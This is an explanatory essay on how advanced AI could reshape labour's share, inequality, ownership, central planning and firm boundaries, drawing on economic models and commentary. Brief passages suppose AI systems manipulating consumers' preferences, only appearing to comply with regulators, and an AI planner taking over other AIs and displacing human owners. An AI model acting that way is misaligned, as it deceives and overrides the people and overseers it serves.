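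Economists measure how easily firms replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using about 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only about 5 percent more, σ is 0.5. A standard formula for output, Y, assumes that σ stays constant:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

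K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. If the owners of each input receive what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

With equal weights (a = 0.5) and k units of capital per worker, capital's share simplifies to k^ρ/(k^ρ + 1), which is 50 percent when k is 1. If k rises to 100 and σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1), the share falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 1 percent. If σ is 2 instead (ρ = 0.5), the share rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

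| Per worker | At the start | Capital up 100 times, σ = 0.5 | Capital up 100 times, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| **Wage** | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.75 |
| **Income from capital** | 0.50 | 0.02 | 27.50 |
| **Capital's share** | 50% | 1% | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, the owners of capital are in the position of the oasis owners. When σ is 2, capital owners receive almost all income, but the wage also rises by more than it does when σ is 0.5. Labour's share can therefore collapse without workers getting poorer, though people who own nothing fall far behind those who own a great deal.

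The historical evidence favours a low σ. Capital's share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports a low value for the United States. Their forecast depends on AI raising σ well above anything in those records.

### From high inequality to a spiral

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel use several versions of it:

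| What the Gini coefficient describes | Value |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | probably well over 0.9 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| Income after full automation, as an illustration | 0.95 |

If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to roughly that for wealth, about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a larger rise because different people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots. Company shares would gain much more, and the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1 percent. The Gini figure of 0.95 is only an example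 of where inequality might settle if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

They doubt that the distribution of wealth would settle. Suppose two equally rich families earn 30 percent a year, and one spends 5 percentage points of that while the other spends nothing. After a century, the spenders have about 2 percent as much wealth as the savers. Rich investors can also invest in young private companies that are closed to small savers, and private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. At present, founders who start with little sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the gains would go to whoever already had money to invest.

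Poor countries would no longer be able to catch up in the usual way, by importing machines and employing underused workers to operate them. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, especially those who saved most and took the right amount of risk. They see a heavy worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

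### Whether labour's share would really reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but thinks it might stop at 70 or 80 percent. People save only if the return covers the value their machines lose each year and pays them for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers might want another 3 percent. Capital would then grow without limit only if one more machine always returned more than 33 percent a year, however many there already were.

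This objection applies to the worked example. With σ at 2, one more unit of capital adds 0.25 + 0.25/√k to yearly output, where k is capital per worker relative to its starting level. That amount falls below 0.33 when k reaches about ten. Saving then only replaces the capital that wears out, and capital's share stays at about 76 percent.

But an obsolete chip still does as many calculations as it did when it was new. It loses value because newer chips do the same work for less, which also makes the next purchase cheaper. Suppose a certain amount of computing power costs $100 this year and will always add at least $25 a year to output. An investor who needs a 33 percent annual return won't buy it. If the same computing power costs $75 next year, she needs only $24.75 a year, so she buys it. Obsolescence therefore delays the growth of capital more than it limits it. A shortage of land or energy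 for machines, which Albrecht also suggests is possible, would be a firmer limit. Even without such a limit, workers could spend decades in an economy where their labour still mattered.

Another objection is that people will want things because a human made them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did two hundred years later. New jobs replaced the old ones, and nobody in 1810 could have imagined some of them, such as professional podcaster. He expects people to keep preferring human artists, podcasters and lovers, however good the machines become. He also finds it inconsistent to assume that people will still envy their richer neighbours but will no longer want what other people make.

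How much work this would provide depends on how spending changes as people get richer. Suppose people spend 20 percent of their income on human performances. If that share stays the same, performers' pay will grow as fast as the economy. If total income rises a hundredfold but spending on performances rises only tenfold, performers will earn ten times as much as before, but their share of total income will fall from 20 percent to 2 percent.

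The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) names this "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. Imas, a guest who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, distinguishes how spending moves between sectors in rich economies from Trammell's question about labour's share in the very long run. Human services could flourish for decades and still shrink to almost nothing as a share of a vastly larger economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share will probably approach zero in the end, and that even if it doesn't, it might settle below 5 percent or go mostly to a few star entertainers. Ben Thompson's point is a good reason to expect some human jobs to survive, but not to expect them to support most people.

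### Comparative advantage when a worker can be copied

If an AI system can do an hour's work for one cent of compute (computing resources), no employer has a reason to pay a person more than one cent for an hour of the same work, whatever her comparative advantage. Many economists expect comparative advantage to keep people in work even if machines are better at everything, but this depends on the better worker's time being limited. For example, a lawyer who earns $300 an hour in court can gain by employing an assistant who types more slowly than she does, because she has only so many hours. If she could copy herself for one cent an hour, a copy would type while she was in court.

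Chips and electricity remain scarce even when AI workers are easy to copy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with this scarcity, assuming that AI can do any kind of work given enough compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is "supplementary", meaning that growth can continue without more of it.

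Restrepo shows that AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AI left some types entirely to people, that work would hold back the whole economy. Comparative advantage does not rule out AI doing every type, because a very large country that trades with a small one may likewise produce both goods and set their relative price.

When all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

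Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker's wage is A times the compute it would take to replace her work. If it takes 10 units of compute to do an hour of her work, and each unit could otherwise produce $2 of goods, her wage is $20 an hour.

With ten such workers and 1,000 units of compute, labour's share is 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. With 100,000 units of compute, the share falls to about 0.1 percent, but the wage is still $20. In Restrepo's model, labour keeps its value, and its share vanishes only because compute grows so much. This corrects one step in Albrecht's analysis, that labour becomes worthless if machines can replace it perfectly. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, or someone would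 automate those jobs too.

Restrepo's figures suggest that labour's share of income could fall a long way. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and the human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. The share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computing than a brain for the same work. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

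Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Since an efficient economy could not gain from the move, the group must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

Wages can fall to one cent an hour without contradicting this result. If an hour of any kind of work costs one cent, a haircut that takes an hour also costs about one cent, so a worker can still exchange an hour of her labour for an hour of someone else's. But if AI companies bid up the price of land, she could afford haircuts and still be unable to pay her rent. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them. He replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though the gain could go to landowners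 rather than workers.

The model's result holds only for the total, so some workers could still lose. If the limit on automation is compute, wages change gradually as people move out of each automated task. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, people whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn very high wages until someone solves the problem, and then their pay may drop suddenly.

### Whether people would remain the owners

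In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he points out several premises that they leave unstated. People would have to survive and thrive, remain the main owners of capital, and keep making sensible investment decisions among minds far more capable than theirs. The law would have to protect private property without limit, even on the scale of galaxies. Their proposed tax would also require a human government strong enough to collect it.

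The premise that people remain the main owners is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's own argument that future wealth will belong to whoever saves most, waits longest and can commit to a plan. An AI that owned property and reinvested everything would fit that description better than any human family. *Dos Capital* calls it odd that their essay considers charitable trusts as future owners but not AIs.

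Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment below the essay, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. He relied on Beren's account of how landowners fell behind industrialists once capital no longer meant mainly farmland. Shareholders in today's AI companies could fall behind in the same way if later AI systems built something more valuable before people knew about it.

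Trammell and Patel set out only to explore what follows from Piketty's model once capital drives growth, without trying to account for everything else AGI might bring. Their calculations don't apply if human ownership becomes meaningless, but that doesn't make their reasoning wrong. However, their essay also advises readers who want a share of the distant future to accumulate capital early and invest boldly. That advice is sound only if the essay's unstated premises are likely enough to act on.

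The critics also disagree about how much the inequality would matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander places rule by a few rich owners on a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. He jokes that the worst outcome in that range is owning a moon, since at least one likely billionaire has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. In the blog's *Open Thread 415*, he accepts that some people might stay richer than their neighbours forever, but thinks ordinary differences in wealth before AGI would then matter for little more than pride.

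A year earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he had listed eight reasons to doubt that present wealth would permanently determine everyone's position. For instance, voters might tire of immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them heavily. But one of his examples shows how easily new gaps could open. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year from the state and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next $50,000.

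Wealth gaps also depend on what the law allows people to sell. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive permanent rights to resources in space and the wealthy buy up other people's galaxies. The essay notes that lawmakers could make those rights non-tradable. That would prevent one route to concentrated ownership, but it would also stop people from exchanging a distant galaxy for something they could use.

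### AI systems as consumers

An AI's electricity could be counted as a cost or as consumption, and the same question arises for the food of enslaved people. If a company runs an AI to translate manuals, the electricity is a cost of translation. If the AI uses its own savings to buy electricity to work on a proof that nobody asked for, the purchase looks more like consumption. *Dos Capital* suggests that "consumption" may not be the right word, since AIs do not consume in the usual sense and much of what they bought might be hard to tell from investment.

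Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. According to the second welfare theorem, a society can, under certain conditions, reach any such outcome by transferring wealth between people and then letting them trade. If voters want poor families to eat better, for example, they can give those families money instead of fixing the price of bread. The theorem lets economists treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems.

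In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) derives seven conditions that the standard proof would need in an economy with superintelligent AIs. One is the familiar mathematical requirement that suitable prices exist. The others concern things economists could usually take for granted when all consumers were human.

Society would have to decide whose welfare counts before it could judge whether resources are used efficiently. Suppose an AI uses 60 megawatts of power for its own projects, and a nearby town could use half of it for heating. If the AI is only equipment, giving the town that half makes people better off and harms nobody. If the AI's welfare counts, the transfer makes the AI worse off, so the present arrangement may already be efficient.

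Consumers would also need reasonably stable wants, but an AI might choose by different standards in different settings. It might put speed first when it buys computing time in one market and safety first in another, with no single ranking behind both choices. Perrier calls this "economic preference superposition". An economist would then need a fixed rule for deciding which ranking measured the AI's welfare. An AI that rewrote its goals after receiving its share of wealth might also no longer want what the transfer was meant to provide. If it copied itself, the number of consumers would change too.

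AI could also change what people want. Suppose the state gives a pensioner $1,000 to heat her home, but an AI seller persuades her that she would rather have a virtual garden. She buys what she now wants, but she is cold, and the transfer has not produced the outcome voters chose. Advertisers already try to change people's preferences, but Perrier worries that a superintelligence could predict and alter them far more effectively.

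Transfers of wealth may also be unable to replace some rights. If no sum could compensate an AI or a person for losing control over their own mind, the law would have to protect that control directly. Finally, regulators would need to be able to tell whether AIs were complying or only appeared to be.

Perrier shows that the standard proof needs these conditions, but does not show that markets would fail without them. Human economies have never met them perfectly, since people are inconsistent and open to persuasion. But economists can usually count the people in a town and assume that each will want roughly the same things next week. With AI consumers, a government that tried to share out wealth fairly might find that the number of consumers and their wants had changed before trading began.

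## Whether AI planning could replace market prices

A government in that position could go further and let an AI decide what the economy makes and who gets it. Most countries leave such decisions largely to markets, where people exchange things by agreement and each person decides what to offer and accept. A price is what a buyer gives up, usually money, for one unit of something. Suppose a carmaker and a bridge builder each want 700 tonnes of steel, but only 1,000 tonnes are available. In a market they bid against each other, and the rising price leads them to order less until their orders add up to 1,000. Under a plan, an official or a computer might assign 600 tonnes to the carmaker and 400 to the builder.

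The carmaker is also planning when it decides how many cars to build. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that everyone agrees somebody must plan, and that the dispute is about who should do it. Under central planning, one authority directs the whole economy, while competition leaves many people to plan separately, each for her own household or business.

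### The socialist calculation debate

The economist Ludwig von Mises started a long debate about central planning with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods. If everyone received the same coupons, beer drinkers would swap other coupons for teetotallers' beer coupons. But the state would own every mine, factory and machine, so nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices.

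Mises thought sensible production would be impossible without market prices. One of his examples was the choice between generating electricity from a river and extending a coal mine. Suppose a dam takes 100,000 tonnes of cement and 1,000 workers, and a mine that yields the same power takes 5,000 tonnes of steel and 1,500 workers. Without prices, a planner has no common unit for comparing the two. But if cement costs $100 a tonne, steel $800 a tonne and a worker $20,000, the dam costs $30 million and the mine $34 million. If cement became scarce and its price rose to $150 a tonne, the dam would cost $35 million and the mine would be cheaper.

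In *Economic calculation*, Denis (2014) agrees that planners need prices for capital goods but finds no argument in Mises's work for why only private owners could generate them. Managers who each controlled some publicly owned machines might trade them, which would also produce prices.

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that planners could direct an economy efficiently. In Lange's scheme, a central board would set the prices of machines and materials. Managers of state enterprises would treat these prices as given, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

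For example, suppose that when copper costs p, factories want 120 − p tonnes and mines produce 2p. If the board starts with a price of 30, factories want 90 tonnes and mines produce 60, so there is a shortage. The board raises the price to 50, but then factories want 70 tonnes and mines produce 100. When it lowers the price to 40, both figures are 80, and the board has found the right price without knowing what the factories do with copper. Lange's scheme would abolish the market for capital goods, but it would keep prices.

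Hayek replied that the board would lack the knowledge it needed. Experts can collect scientific knowledge in one place, but much of what matters in business is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will come free next week. Such facts change daily and disappear when officials turn them into statistics. A table might show that a city has 400 delivery vans, but not that the one nearest the fish market has a broken refrigerator.

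Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who still needs to know something about the rest of the economy. He used tin to show how prices provide that information. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to something else. They only need to know the price, and most of them never learn why tin became scarce.

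Hayek also doubted that managers in Lange's scheme would follow their instructions. As Jacek Kochanowicz explains in an introduction to Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate them and what would stop them from cheating. The board would need many inspectors to check their calculations.

By 1948 most economists thought the socialists had won the debate, as Denis recounts, but the collapse of the Soviet Union revived the claim that Mises had been right. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in a foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and over 90 million work quotas. Its own statisticians found that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. This is strong evidence against Soviet planning, but the Soviet Union never tried Lange's scheme or planned its whole economy by computer. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't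 fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning in 1962, but the authorities refused to pay for it. The network would have cost the equivalent of more than a trillion dollars today.

Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations for an economy's prices in less than a second, and would spare people the booms and slumps of a market that finds its prices by trial and error. He admitted that planners would still have to use the market for problems too large for any computer. AI has revived his hope. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, thinks it offers "for the first time, a real alternative to the market signals". In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) suggests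 that the debate has reopened because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle.

A planner faces four problems, and Lange's computer would help only with the first, which is to compute a good plan from the available data. The planner also has to gather knowledge from millions of people, some of it tacit, meaning that they cannot easily put it into words. It has to get them to report truthfully even when they would gain by lying. Finally, it has to discover things that nobody yet knows, such as whether people will like a product that does not exist.

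### Why ownership affects effort

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI could help with both computation and tacit knowledge. They start from a theory of ownership that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a baker spends months perfecting a bread that only her landlord's oven can bake. The landlord can then demand a large part of the profit, because she has nothing to sell without the oven. She will put less work into the bread if she expects this. Owning the oven would let her refuse his terms and still earn something.

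In the model, a headquarters and two local managers run two cafés. They first agree on who will own the shops and ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings using the Shapley value. Each party's share is the amount it would add to the earnings by joining the business, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

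Three parties can arrive in six orders. In three of these, a manager arrives before headquarters and has only what she can produce alone, because the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters. In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she arrives last and completes the group. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what the effort adds when she works alone, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus a third of what it adds when all three take part.

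Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. Alpha (α), which measures a manager's independence, is what her extra effort adds when she runs her café alone, as a fraction of what it adds when she runs it with headquarters. Lambda (λ), which measures the benefit of coordination, is how many times more her effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.

Let v be what a manager's extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λv/6. If she owns her own café, it is v/6 + αv/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

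λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Proposition 1 therefore states that central ownership produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Central ownership can also win below the threshold if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

This result assumes that a café is useful to whoever owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next suppose, following Hayek, that each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, the other café is worthless. Owning it gives headquarters no benefit from coordination, and the managers lose what they could have earned alone. Proposition 2 states that local ownership then produces more, however large λ is.

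### When headquarters can learn what the managers know

AI could make local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI systems can read old paper records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns in data that no person would notice. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but an AI with every till receipt could now identify them. If headquarters can own both this knowledge and the ovens, Proposition 1 applies again.

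The table shows how this reverses the result. Suppose a manager's extra week of effort adds $600 when she works with headquarters and one café. If α is 0.2, the same week adds $120 when she works alone. If λ is 2, it adds $1,200 when headquarters can coordinate both cafés.

| What the extra week adds | Weight | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns them but lacks the managers' knowledge | Headquarters owns the cafés and the knowledge |
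|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With everyone** | 1/3 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| **With headquarters only** | 1/6 | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| **Alone** | 1/2 | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| **Manager's reward** | | **$560** | **$500** | **$600** |

Each manager gains more from her effort if she owns her café ($560 against $500) while the knowledge stays with the managers, but once headquarters can hold it, she gains more if headquarters owns everything ($600 against $560).

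In the model, a manager works harder once her employer can copy what she knows, because her effort still adds something that nobody else can. If the AI could also learn what the neighbourhood likes without her, her effort would add nothing, and headquarters would have little reason to employ her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn in their conclusion that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills.

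Headquarters also has to be able to use all this information. Proposition 3 extends the model to N managers and supposes that headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can process 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can process 50, and 1.2 if it can process all 100. Human executives can attend to only a few things at once, so faster AI could move many decisions to headquarters even if local managers knew as much as before.

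### Evidence from shops and large firms

Firms began to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each shop would stock.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also collect figures on the growth of large firms in the United States:

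| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Four largest retailers' share of retail sales** | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| **Share of retail spending at firms with fewer than 100 employees** | over 50% (1982) | about 25% (2017) |
| **Ten largest companies' share of stock-market value** | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

Across the private sector, the share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms investing more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

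These figures fit the model but are a weak test of it. A chain can grow because it buys more cheaply, or because regulators allow it to take over its rivals. A large firm can also leave many decisions to its branches, so its size does not show who decides. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases are more relevant, because headquarters in both took over decisions that shop managers used to make. But two famous chains cannot show how common this is, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue as AI becomes more powerful.

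### From a firm to an economy

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as easily decentralize decisions as centralize them. In many franchises, headquarters has the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while local managers follow a manual. An AI with that knowledge could forecast demand and manage stock for a café, which might then leave the franchise and become independent. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, since 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and deliveries without deciding what they sell.

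Such an AI would raise α in the model, because a manager could achieve more on her own. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can flow outward, but expect large benefits from coordination to outweigh this. The model cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not determine whether AI will raise λ more than 1 + 3α. The answer probably differs between industries, since an electricity grid gains far more from coordination than two hairdressers in different towns do.

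Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with using this model to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He points out that, by the same logic, the outward flow of knowledge would bring a new age of small entrepreneurs. His doubt seems justified. Firms have always replaced some market dealings with internal planning, as Coase pointed out, but they use market prices to plan. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because it knows what land, lorries and drivers cost. Mises made the same point about the state-owned firms of 1920, which he described as an oasis of socialism in a society that still used money and exchange. A chain that plans badly also loses customers to its rivals, but a planner running the whole economy would have no rivals.

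### Which of the planner's problems superintelligence would ease

Superintelligence would help more with computing the plan than with the other three problems. Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to draw up one complete and consistent annual plan. A computer about 260 million times as fast would need only an hour, and the fastest supercomputers have sped up by more than that since the mid-1980s. The number of products has also grown, and a good plan still requires good data. But a planner would only need a better plan than markets produce, not a perfect one. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that AI cannot reliably predict complex systems, or even the toss of a coin. Firms in a market would face the same limit, so the argument does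 not show that planning would do worse.

Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She picks up on his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, but she could not list these cues. The essay argues that no amount of processing power could replace her understanding. But it concedes that people once thought driving needed the same kind of unspoken skill, and cars now drive themselves. A planner has to predict whether the borrower will repay, which doesn't require experiencing the meeting as she does. An AI that had watched a million such meetings might make that prediction better than she could.

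The essay's other objection is that someone must choose what to record. A transcript of a meeting, for example, leaves out the handshake. Cameras and microphones would capture more, but many people would refuse to live under them. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, adds that some knowledge does not exist until a person has to choose. She would not know what a can of sparkling water was worth to her until she reached a café after walking five miles in the heat. An AI could estimate that value from what thousands of other thirsty walkers had paid. But if a planner abolished prices, people would no longer create those records by spending their own money, and the AI's estimates would become less reliable as tastes changed.

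A more intelligent planner may not make people more honest. According to Maltsev, Soviet planners set a factory's planned profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10 percent, a factory that spent 200 instead of 100 would raise its planned profit from 10 to 20. A better rule would avoid this, and sensors could stop a factory from hiding steel. But no sensor can measure how much a family wants a larger flat, and a family that knew the AI was watching could pretend to be more crowded than it was. If people had AI agents to argue for them, those agents would exaggerate too, and they might be as capable as the planner.

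Economists who work on mechanism design, a field Kiesling traces to Hayek's former student Leonid Hurwicz, look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Suppose three clinics want one scanner, which is worth $90,000 to the first, $70,000 to the second and $40,000 to the third. If the planner gives it free to whichever clinic reports the highest value, all three will exaggerate. If the winner has to pay the second-highest report, the first clinic gets the scanner for $70,000 by telling the truth. The second could win by reporting $100,000, but it would then pay $90,000 for something worth $70,000 to it. This rule works because the winner has to pay, which means the planner has brought back a price.

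In a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a "procedure for discovering facts" that would otherwise stay unknown or unused (Hayek 2002, English translation). He compared it to a sporting event, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance. Cosmos Institute gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and most of the company opposed the product. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one.

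A superintelligence could simulate many products and test the most promising ones on real customers, which might speed up discovery enormously. But a single planner has only one judgement. Suppose an unusual idea has a 10 percent chance of appealing to any one investor. If 20 investors judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With a single planner, the chance is 10 percent. The planner could set aside money for ideas it thought were bad, but it would still have to choose among them or let other people choose. Markets could also lose this advantage if all 20 investors relied on the same AI model, because they might all reject the same idea.

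Cosmos Institute concludes that anyone who wants to replace markets should have to prove that the alternative works, because an entrepreneur who is wrong loses only her own money, while a society that gives up prices cannot reverse the decision. The caution is reasonable, but a government could test AI planning on a limited scale by letting an AI plan electricity or hospital beds for a few years and comparing the results with those of a neighbouring region. Such a trial would have the same weakness as the evidence from Walmart, because the planner could still look up prices in the rest of the economy.

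### An economy full of AIs, or one AI that runs it

AI could make the planner more capable, but it could also make the economy harder to plan. If firms and households used AI agents, they could change their orders every second and react to the plan as soon as they saw it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

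Suppose a planner controls a tenth of the world's computing power and AI agents with their own goals control the rest. The planner would have to reproduce the agents' reasoning to work out exactly what they would do, which could take nine times the computing power it has. According to Denis, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler claimed that Hayek had proved a similar limit, that no mind or computer inside a society can hold an accurate enough model of the whole. Denis looked for the proof in Hayek's work and could not find it. The planner may not need a complete model, since weather forecasters do useful work without tracking every molecule. But AI agents, unlike the weather, can change their plans in response to a forecast, and they would have good reason to find out where the planner's model was wrong.

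The planner could avoid this problem by taking over the other AIs. If one AI ran every mine, factory and shop through copies of itself that kept the same goals, the copies would have no reason to lie to one another. They could share what they learned about local conditions directly, though a distant copy, such as one on Mars, would have to make some decisions alone because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. There would be no market for machines or materials, because the AI would have nobody to buy them from.

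An AI planner would still need something like prices. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the data could not rethink the whole economy after every small change, so it would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it was worth in its other uses. Suppose the last tonne of copper used in motors adds 5 units of whatever the AI values, and the last tonne used in pipes adds 3. Moving a tonne from pipes to motors gains 2, and the AI should keep moving copper until the last tonne adds the same in both, perhaps 4. That number is copper's shadow price. Nobody pays it or earns a living from it, but the AI can use it to decide where copper should go, much as Hayek's manufacturers use the market price of tin to decide how much tin to use. Lange wanted planners to use shadow prices for long-term investment, where he thought market prices were a poor guide.

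People might still trade under such an AI. If it gave every household the same food and furniture, people would swap what they did not want, as Mises expected beer drinkers and teetotallers to do. But they would trade only the goods the AI had allocated to them.

Acemoglu considers this kind of power a serious objection to AI planning even if the AI could do everything markets do. He pointed out in Project Syndicate in 2023 that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened even though Stalin had enough information, which he used to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu does not think markets remove the danger, since a few AI companies already hold a great deal of information and most people might one day get theirs from the same model. He therefore favours regulation that keeps control of information spread out.

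The four problems have given people some protection from planners. A government that depends on farmers to report their harvests and try new seeds has a reason to treat them well enough that they cooperate, although Stalin's government often used force instead. An AI planner that could learn everything it needed without the farmers' help would lack even that reason.

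## Firms, contracts and markets run by AI agents

Even in a market economy, firms plan much of their work internally. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well. He answered that using a market costs money. A furniture maker who hires a different driver for every delivery has to find each one, agree on a price and check that the table arrived. If she employs a driver, she avoids most of that trouble but has to supervise him, and supervision gets harder as her business grows. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises Coase's argument as saying that a firm's boundary lies where organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market.

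Suppose a company needs 100 tasks done each month, and the work itself costs the same whoever does it. Buying a task outside adds t dollars for searching, bargaining and checking. Managing tasks inside adds m dollars for the first, 2m for the second and so on, because managers have more to keep track of. The company should keep adding tasks until the nth costs as much to manage as to buy, which means mn = t, or

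n = t/m

| | t | m | Tasks done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | $30 | $0.50 | 60 |
| **Cheaper bargaining** | $15 | $0.50 | 30 |
| **Cheaper management** | $30 | $0.25 | all 100 |
| **Both** | $15 | $0.25 | 60 |

AI agents that find and check suppliers would lower t and shrink the company. AI that supervises work would lower m and enlarge it, as when the headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example becomes able to oversee more cafés. If both costs halve, the company stays the same size but spends half as much on organising. Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller therefore depends on which cost falls further.

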